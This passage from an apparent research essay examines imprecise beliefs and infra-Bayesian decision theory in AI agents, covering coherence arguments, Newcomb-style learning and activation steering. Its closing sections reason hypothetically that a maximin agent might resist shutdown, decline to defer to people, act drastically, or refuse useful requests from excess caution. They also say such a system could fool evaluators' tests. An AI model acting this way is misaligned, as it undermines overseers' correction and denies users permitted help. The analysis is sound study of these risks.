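Besides changing prompts, Tak and colleagues added a pattern meant to represent sadness to the models' activations. Sadness makes people less averse to unknown odds, and the added pattern made Qwen3-4B and the reasoning version of Olmo3-7B choose the known urn less often. When they instead used a prompt to make Qwen3-4B act sad, it chose the known urn slightly more often. Sadness carries no information about the balls, so these interventions probably changed how the models chose rather than what they believed about the urn. The experiment doesn't show whether or where the models represent the urn's possible contents.

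A more direct approach would be to train a probe to tell missing knowledge from chance, for example by distinguishing a coin of unknown bias from one known to be fair. Success would not show that the model has a credal set. A forecaster with precise beliefs also has to tell the two coins apart to update correctly after the first toss, and a second-order distribution over the bias is enough to do so. Ordinary prediction training therefore rewards the distinction. The probe would be evidence of a credal set only if editing the representation it found changed the model's price for a bet on heads separately from its price for a bet on tails, as in the test described earlier.

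The infra-Bayesian update has been studied even less. Nobody appears to have told a language model that a ball is not yellow and then checked whether its next bet depends on what it would have won if the ball had been yellow. A first test would need only a few hundred prompts, with a second, irrelevant prize to control for distraction.

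## What follows for decision-theoretic models of AI?

Many arguments about advanced AI assume that a capable agent will act like an expected-utility maximiser with precise beliefs. An agent with imprecise beliefs may not act this way, so the reasons for expecting capable agents to do so matter.

### The argument from exploitation

The usual reason for modelling advanced AI as maximising expected utility is that other agents could exploit an AI that didn't. *There are no coherence theorems*, an essay that criticises this argument, says it starts from theorems that supposedly show that an agent is liable to follow dominated strategies unless we can represent it as maximising expected utility. A strategy is dominated if another available strategy is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none. The argument then claims that sufficiently advanced agents won't follow dominated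 strategies, so we will be able to represent them as maximising expected utility. Writers often add that such agents would gather resources and resist being shut down.

The essay replies that no such theorems exist. The most famous candidate, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, shows that preferences fit expected utility if and only if they satisfy four axioms: completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity. The theorem doesn't mention dominated strategies. Completeness requires that for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent.

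An agent can also have a preferential gap between two options, meaning that it neither prefers one to the other nor is indifferent between them. For example, someone might be unable to choose between a Fabergé egg and their lost wedding album. If they were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make them prefer it, but they may well still be unable to choose. An imprecise agent that uses maximality has gaps like this, since raising the prize on black from 1 to 1.01 left it free to choose either bet.

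Gaps can leave an agent open to exploitation. Suppose an agent prefers A to a slightly worse version, A−, but has a gap between each of them and B. It might swap A for B and then B for A−, ending up with something worse than it started with. The essay's remedy is a policy of never choosing an option worse than one the agent has already turned down, so an agent that has swapped A for B keeps B. If the agent's preferences are transitive and it knows which offers are coming, this policy never forces it to act against a preference. *Let's look for coherence theorems* states the general claim about dominated strategies more precisely and tries to disprove it.

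This defence doesn't help a maximin agent, whose preferences are complete because it gives every bet a single number. A maximin agent instead violates independence, which says that anyone who prefers X to Y must also prefer a coin toss between X and Z to a coin toss between Y and Z. In Ellsberg's urn, a maximin agent prefers a sure 0.1 to a bet on black, which has a lower expectation of 0. Now suppose each option is replaced by a fair coin toss between that option and a bet on yellow. The toss involving the sure 0.1 has a lower expectation of 0.05, while the toss involving the bet on black is worth 1/3 whatever the mix of black and yellow, so the agent's preference reverses.

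Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* offers a way to exploit violations of each axiom. According to *There are no coherence theorems*, his arguments for the other three axioms assume completeness, so they don't apply to an agent with incomplete preferences. But a maximin agent's preferences are complete, so it isn't exempt on those grounds. Whether someone can exploit it depends on how it updates and whether it looks ahead.

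Suppose the agent holds a ticket that pays 1 on red or yellow. Before the draw, a trader offers to swap it for a ticket on black or yellow for a fee of 0.3. The lower expectation is 1/3 for the old ticket and 2/3 for the new one, so the swap looks worthwhile. If the ball then turns out not to be yellow, the trader offers to swap the agent's ticket, which can now pay only on black, for one on red, for another 0.3.

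| Maximin agent | Before the draw | After "not yellow" | Compared with keeping the first ticket |
|---|---|---|---|
| updates each distribution separately, doesn't look ahead | swaps | swaps back | loses 0.3 if yellow, 0.6 otherwise |
| updates each distribution separately, looks ahead | declines | | no change |
| uses the infra-Bayesian update | swaps | declines | loses 0.3 if yellow, 1.3 if red, gains 0.7 if black |

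The first agent loses money whatever colour comes up. The second avoids this only by refusing a swap it would have liked to make and keep. The infra-Bayesian agent makes the swap and keeps the new ticket. It has taken a risk, but its strategy isn't dominated.

### Refusing both sides of a bet

An agent can also avoid losses by not betting, as the imprecise agent in the ticket test did at prices between 0.2 and 0.6, but it may miss gains. If the true chance of E is 0.5, buying at 0.3 would have earned an average of 0.2 per ticket. The missed gain can approach 0.4 per ticket, the width of that price range.

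Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, argues that missed gains are serious enough to rule out imprecise beliefs. Each of his two bets, described earlier, loses 10 or wins 15, and taking both guarantees a gain of 5. An agent with a precise belief takes bet A if its probability for heads is below 0.6 and bet B if that probability is above 0.4, so it always takes at least one. Elga argues that most decision rules for imprecise beliefs permit an agent to refuse both bets, and that no perfectly rational agent would refuse both.

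Elga (2012) concedes in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* that a maximin agent escapes his argument if it foresees both offers. Bradley and Steele (2014) reply in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* that Elga's assumptions about sequences of choices are too strong. Chandler also argues in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp* that Elga does not establish his conclusion.

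The escape depends on how likely the second offer is. Suppose the agent's probability for heads ranges from 0.1 to 0.8, the range Elga uses in his paper. Bet A alone has a lower expectation of −5. If the agent thinks bet B will follow with probability $q$, accepting A has a lower expectation of

$$-5(1-q)+5q=10q-5,$$

so the agent accepts only if $q$ is above 1/2. *There are no coherence theorems* would blame a refusal below that point on the agent's ignorance of what is coming, since its preferences needn't be at fault. That seems right, but the missed gain is still real. It could be common for an AI system that runs as many separate copies. If one copy sees only bet A and another sees only bet B, both refuse, and their owner misses a sure 5.

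The risk of exploitation therefore gives capable agents a reason to plan ahead and keep to their plans, but not to have precise beliefs. This weakens the predictions about resources and shutdown less than one might hope. If extra money or computing power raises an agent's expected payoff under every distribution in its set, it also raises the lowest of these payoffs, which is what a maximin agent maximizes, so the agent would want it for the same reasons as a Bayesian.

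### When the environment responds to the policy

Standard models of learning usually assume that the environment responds only to what an agent does. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies environments that also respond to the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions. For example, suppose a company tests careful driving in its self-driving cars on randomly chosen days. Other drivers can't tell which days those are, and careful driving prevents accidents while making journeys only slightly longer. Once everyone knows that the cars are always careful, some drivers cut them off, which makes journeys much slower and removes some of the safety benefit.

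Newcomb's problem is the standard example in philosophy. An agent can take just an opaque box, or both that box and a transparent one containing a small prize. A predictor has put a large prize in the opaque box only if it expected the agent to leave the transparent one. Philosophers call taking only the opaque box one-boxing and taking both two-boxing.

In Bell and colleagues' version, the predictor knows the probability $p$ with which the agent one-boxes, and fills the opaque box with that probability. One-boxing then has an expected reward of $10p$ and two-boxing has one of $5+10p$. Two-boxing is better by 5 whatever $p$ is. But the expected reward of the policy as a whole is

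$$p\cdot10p+(1-p)(5+10p)=5+5p,$$

which is highest when the agent always one-boxes. That policy earns 10 a round, while always two-boxing earns 5.

A value-based learner estimates the reward from each action and increasingly takes the one with the highest estimate. Bell and colleagues prove that if the estimates become accurate and the learner ends up taking only the actions with the highest estimates, it can settle only on a ratifiable policy, meaning one whose every action is best for an agent known to follow it. The only ratifiable policy here is always two-boxing, which is also the worst policy available. The theorem also covers learners that store their estimates in a neural network, provided the estimates become accurate.

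The ratifiable policy can also be optimal. In another of their problems, Death predicts whether the agent will go to Damascus or Aleppo and waits there. The agent gets a reward of 10 if it avoids Death, 5 if it meets Death in Aleppo and 0 if it meets Death in Damascus. If it goes to Aleppo with probability $a$, the two cities give the same expected reward when $10(1-a)+5a=10a$, so $a=2/3$. This policy is both ratifiable and optimal, and simulated learners reached it reliably if they reduced their exploration slowly enough. In other problems, learners may never settle on a policy. For example, in a version of rock-paper-scissors where the penalty for losing is ten times the reward for winning, they kept changing which move they favoured.

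Bell and colleagues leave policy-gradient methods for future work. These methods adjust the policy directly and are common in training neural networks, but the usual form seems to have the same problem. It raises the probability of actions that earn more than the alternatives under the current policy. In the Newcomb problem above, it leaves out the policy's effect on what is in the box. It therefore calculates the slope of the expected reward with respect to $p$ as $10p-(5+10p)=-5$ and reduces one-boxing, even though the expected reward is $5+5p$, which has a slope of $+5$.

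A learner can avoid this mistake by testing whole policies. If it one-boxed 90% of the time for many rounds and then 10% of the time for many rounds, it would earn averages of 9.5 and 5.5. Bell and colleagues mention recent work on networks that predict the reward of an entire policy, though they say it isn't yet clear how practical that is. They also note that the problem disappears if the predictor forecasts the action itself with a fixed accuracy and the agent can't randomise in secret. An ordinary learner then finds the opaque box full more often when it one-boxes, so it learns to one-box.

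### What the Newcomb experiment tested

Aryal and colleagues gave their infra-Bayesian agent a Newcomb problem with a prize of 10 in the opaque box and 1 in the transparent one. If the predictor's accuracy is $\alpha$ and the agent one-boxes with probability $p$, the predictor expects one-boxing with probability

$$p(2\alpha-1)+(1-\alpha).$$

The agent gets 10 with this probability, and another 1 whenever it two-boxes. Its expected reward is therefore

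$$10\big[p(2\alpha-1)+1-\alpha\big]+(1-p).$$

The slope with respect to $p$ is $10(2\alpha-1)-1$. When the accuracy $\alpha$ is above 0.55, the slope is positive and always one-boxing is best. At an accuracy of 0.9, always one-boxing earns 9 and always two-boxing earns 2. At exactly 0.55, every policy earns 5.5.

The agent chose the best policy at every accuracy the researchers tested, but it didn't have to learn anything. They gave it the rewards and the predictor's accuracy, and its beliefs never changed. It succeeded because it calculated the value of each whole policy in a list and took the best. Since the accuracy was known, considering the worst case made no difference, and a Bayesian agent that compared the same policies with the same formula would have made the same choices.

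Imprecision alone would have led an agent to two-box. Suppose the agent's credal set contains every probability from 0 to 1 that the opaque box is full, and the agent assumes that its choice doesn't affect the contents. The worst case for both actions is an empty box. One-boxing then earns 0 and two-boxing earns 1, so the agent two-boxes under the maximin rule.

A better test of imprecision would hide the predictor's exact accuracy, for example by telling the agent only that it lies between 0.5 and 0.9. Always one-boxing would then guarantee at least 5 on average, and always two-boxing at least 2, but one-boxing half the time would earn an average of 5.5 whatever the accuracy is. No policy guarantees more, so the maximin agent would toss a fair coin to choose. A Bayesian who considered every accuracy in the range equally likely would always one-box and expect to earn 7.

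Aryal and colleagues say that their agent one-boxes for the correct reason, unlike an agent that treats its choice as evidence about the prediction. Their experiment can't support that distinction, because both agents make the same choice.

### How the theory represents a predictor

Infra-Bayesian theory has its own way of handling predictors, which relies on a set of environments. On AXRP, Kosoy said the theory basically solves Newcomb's problem and similar paradoxes. She later told Filan, in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, that these problems are non-realizable by nature. The predictor simulates the agent, so the agent can't also simulate the predictor.

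The agent's hypothesis therefore contains one environment for each possible prediction. If the agent's action contradicts an environment's prediction, the agent receives an infinite reward there, which Appel and Kosoy call Nirvana. The worst case is never an environment with an infinite reward, so the agent plans as though the prediction will be right. With a perfect predictor and the prizes above, the values are as follows.

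| Policy | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing | Lowest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| one-box | 10 | infinite | 10 |
| two-box | infinite | 1 | 1 |

The set is essential to this method, but pessimism about the world has little to do with the result. An agent that assumed the *best* case would also one-box if wrong predictions carried an infinite penalty. Kosoy uses the worst case because it guarantees the agent a minimum reward if the true environment is anywhere in the set.

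As *Infra-Bayesianism Distillation* explains, in Newcomb's problem the infra-Bayesian agent behaves like an agent that follows evidential decision theory (treating its choice as evidence) and is certain that the predictor is right. The two agents differ in counterfactual mugging, where a predictor tosses a fair coin. On tails, it asks the agent for 100. On heads, it pays the agent, say, 10,000, but only if it predicted that the agent would pay on tails. After seeing tails, the evidential agent refuses, because paying would only lose it 100. The infra-Bayesian agent still counts the heads branch in its offset. Paying is worth $\frac12\times10{,}000-\frac12\times100=4{,}950$ and refusing is worth 0, so it pays.

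The method does not recommend one-boxing if the agent can see inside both boxes. Suppose the predictor fills the large box only if it expects the agent to one-box on seeing it full. In an environment where the box is empty, the prediction may be wrong, but the agent never sees a full box and so cannot prove it wrong. The agent therefore gets no infinite reward and can get only 1, whatever it would have done with a full box. For the method to recommend one-boxing, the hypothesis has to refer directly to the agent's policy.

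None of this shows that training would lead a network to one-box. The infinite reward exists only in the agent's hypotheses, and a training program can't provide it. *Why Infrabayesian Epistemics Should Permit Winning At Causally-Weird Decision Theory Puzzles* (2025) tries to explain why infra-Bayesian learners should have better guarantees of reaching winning policies, but its author admits that the argument isn't rigorous and doubts that it holds together. For a network trained on reward, whether training compares actions or whole policies seems to matter more than whether the network's beliefs are precise.

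### Would real AI systems be like this?

*My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety* objects that many learning algorithms don't look Bayesian at all. In a reply included in the essay, Kosoy said she wasn't making any strong claims about what the algorithms do. A regret bound is a standard for an algorithm's performance, however the algorithm works inside. A network could meet such a standard without a credal set, just as the network trained on the worst of two coins could meet its objective by always forecasting 0.5.

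According to one critic of infra-Bayesianism, Kosoy also makes the bolder guess that sufficiently advanced agents will depart from Bayesian coherence in the way the theory describes. If so, infra-Bayesianism would be an ideal that real systems approximate, and understanding it would help explain them.

Part of the case for this guess is Kosoy's point to Filan that a wrong model of the unpredictable bits in her string can stop a Bayesian from learning the predictable ones. Suppose the even bits are always 0 and a third of the odd bits are 1, in no pattern. One hypothesis gets the even bits right but treats each odd bit as a fair coin toss. Another gives each even bit a 5% chance of being 1 but is right about the odd bits. The first has an average log loss of 0.693 per pair of bits and the second 0.688, so the Bayesian eventually becomes almost certain of the second and stays wrong about the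 even bits. An imprecise hypothesis that correctly predicts the even bits and makes no prediction about the odd ones avoids this. But so does a precise hypothesis that is right about the even bits and gives each odd bit a 1/3 chance of being 1, and prediction training would favour the precise one.

The critic doubts Kosoy's guess because the first dangerous AI systems might not be very coherent, in which case neither theory would describe them well. The critic's other doubt comes from infra-Bayesian physicalism, which Kosoy and Appel developed to extend infra-Bayesianism to agents that are part of the world they reason about.

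In most models of learning, an agent's hypotheses predict its own observations. A physicalist hypothesis instead describes the whole universe and the outputs of every possible program. The agent knows its own program and looks for places where the universe is running it. Roughly, the universe runs a program if the physical world would look different had the program's output been different. The agent's goals are also about programs. For instance, it might want the universe to run programs that correspond to happy people.

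These goals must obey the monotonicity principle, under which the agent can never prefer that a program *not* run. This is because the agent can be certain that a program is running but never that it isn't, since a more detailed description of physics might always reveal it somewhere. Suppose a program amounts to a person suffering, and the agent can switch off the only computer known to run it. In the worst case, the program is also running somewhere else, so switching off the computer doesn't improve the worst case and the agent has no reason to do it. Kosoy called this the "weirdest and most controversial" part of the framework and said she didn't understand it well.

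The critic suspects that the principle is a sign of a deeper problem, and so doubts that highly optimised agents would reason from the worst case. This is a good objection to physicalism as it stands, but a weaker one to imprecise beliefs in general, because the principle comes from the physicalist rule for deciding which programs are running. An agent with a credal set over how many people will suffer can prefer actions that reduce the number. But the same indifference can arise with any credal set whose worst case the agent can't improve, as in the meteor example.

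Researchers also disagree about where the theory could be applied in current systems. In a discussion with Kosoy, one researcher argued that a version able to compete with language models would probably change the loss, the optimiser or the software around the model so that the model generalises more cautiously. Pre-training already produces networks that learn patterns from their input, and he couldn't see how infra-Bayesianism would apply to pure prediction. He also thought that theorems about environments without traps would have little to do with making a language-model agent safe.

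A second researcher instead pictured a pre-trained model as something like a collection of small circuits weighted by how well they fit the data. The circuits with the most weight would do some learning of their own, but it is hard to say what assumptions they learn with. He suggested using networks similar to current ones to build agents that plan with an explicit model of the world. These agents might be more transparent than ones trained by rewarding whole chains of reasoning, though he called the idea very speculative.

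Kosoy replied that she doesn't usually consider a safer language-model agent a viable route to aligned AI. She wants to develop the theory of agents first, because she thinks no one can be confident about which approach is promising until that is done. She also declined to discuss rough implementations of infra-Bayesianism in public because she thought the information might be dangerous.

The first researcher's view best fits the results on training. Training on prediction over a fixed mixture of tasks rewards precise forecasts, so any pressure towards imprecision would have to come from later training or how the system handles unfamiliar inputs. Kosoy's guess concerns much more advanced agents and could be right even if no current network has a credal set.

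### What would change for safety

Imprecise beliefs would make a system's choices harder to predict from tests. An evaluator who sees a system refuse a ticket on E at 0.3 might conclude that it gives E a probability below 0.3, and so expect it to be willing to pay 0.7 for a ticket on not-E. A system whose probability for E ranges from 0.2 to 0.6 would also refuse the first ticket, but it would refuse the second at any price above 0.4.

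The evaluator could also misread the system's goals. If the evaluator assumes that the system gives E a probability of 0.4, they would infer from its limit of 0.2 on E that it values the prize at half its face value. From its limit of 0.4 on not-E, they would infer that it values the same prize at two thirds. Both figures are wrong, because the system values the prize in full and is uncertain about E. An infra-Bayesian system would be even harder to test, because its choice after an observation can depend on the payoffs in outcomes that the observation ruled out. A test that recreates the present situation but omits those payoffs may not predict what the system does in use.

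Imprecision could make a system more willing to ask for help. Suppose an action earns 1 under one hypothesis and loses 9 under another, while asking a person for help earns 0.9 under both. A Bayesian acts if it gives the second hypothesis a probability below 1%. A maximin agent that can't assign probabilities to the two hypotheses asks until the evidence rules out the second. Cohen and Hutter's learner shows similar caution when its leading models conflict, even though its prior is precise.

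Kosoy's earlier work on delegation also shows how a Bayesian agent can defer to a person. As *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety* describes it, the agent chooses at each step between acting and letting the person act. It takes only actions it is fairly confident the person might have taken, and it hands over control less often as it learns. The proof shows that if the person avoids traps and sometimes takes the best action, the agent also avoids traps and its performance approaches the best possible.

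Without such assumptions, a maximin agent may not defer at all. If its credal set allows for the person giving disastrous advice, asking also has a bad worst case. The agent may resist shutdown for the same reason. Suppose it can guarantee itself a value of 3 by staying on, and being switched off could be worth anything from 0 to 8 by its own standards. A maximin agent resists because the worst case of being switched off is 0, whereas a Bayesian agent that expects a value of 4 from being switched off allows it.

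The maximin rule can favour drastic action over doing nothing. Suppose a drastic intervention is sure to cause a loss of 50, while doing nothing leads to a loss of 100 with a probability between 0 and 0.6. The worst expected loss from doing nothing is 60, so the maximin agent intervenes. A Bayesian that put the probability at 0.2 would expect a loss of only 20 and do nothing. The maximin agent is cautious about its own payoffs, so its caution protects people only if those payoffs properly reflect harm to them.

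When the payoffs do count such harm, the agent is likely to be too cautious instead. In Aryal and colleagues' mostly safe worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent kept avoiding an arm that was almost always harmless. A similarly cautious assistant might refuse useful requests because it couldn't rule out a rare disaster, and its developers would be tempted to train it to be more helpful. If that training rewarded average performance on mostly harmless requests, it would push the assistant towards a Bayesian's bolder choices, even on the few requests where caution was justified.
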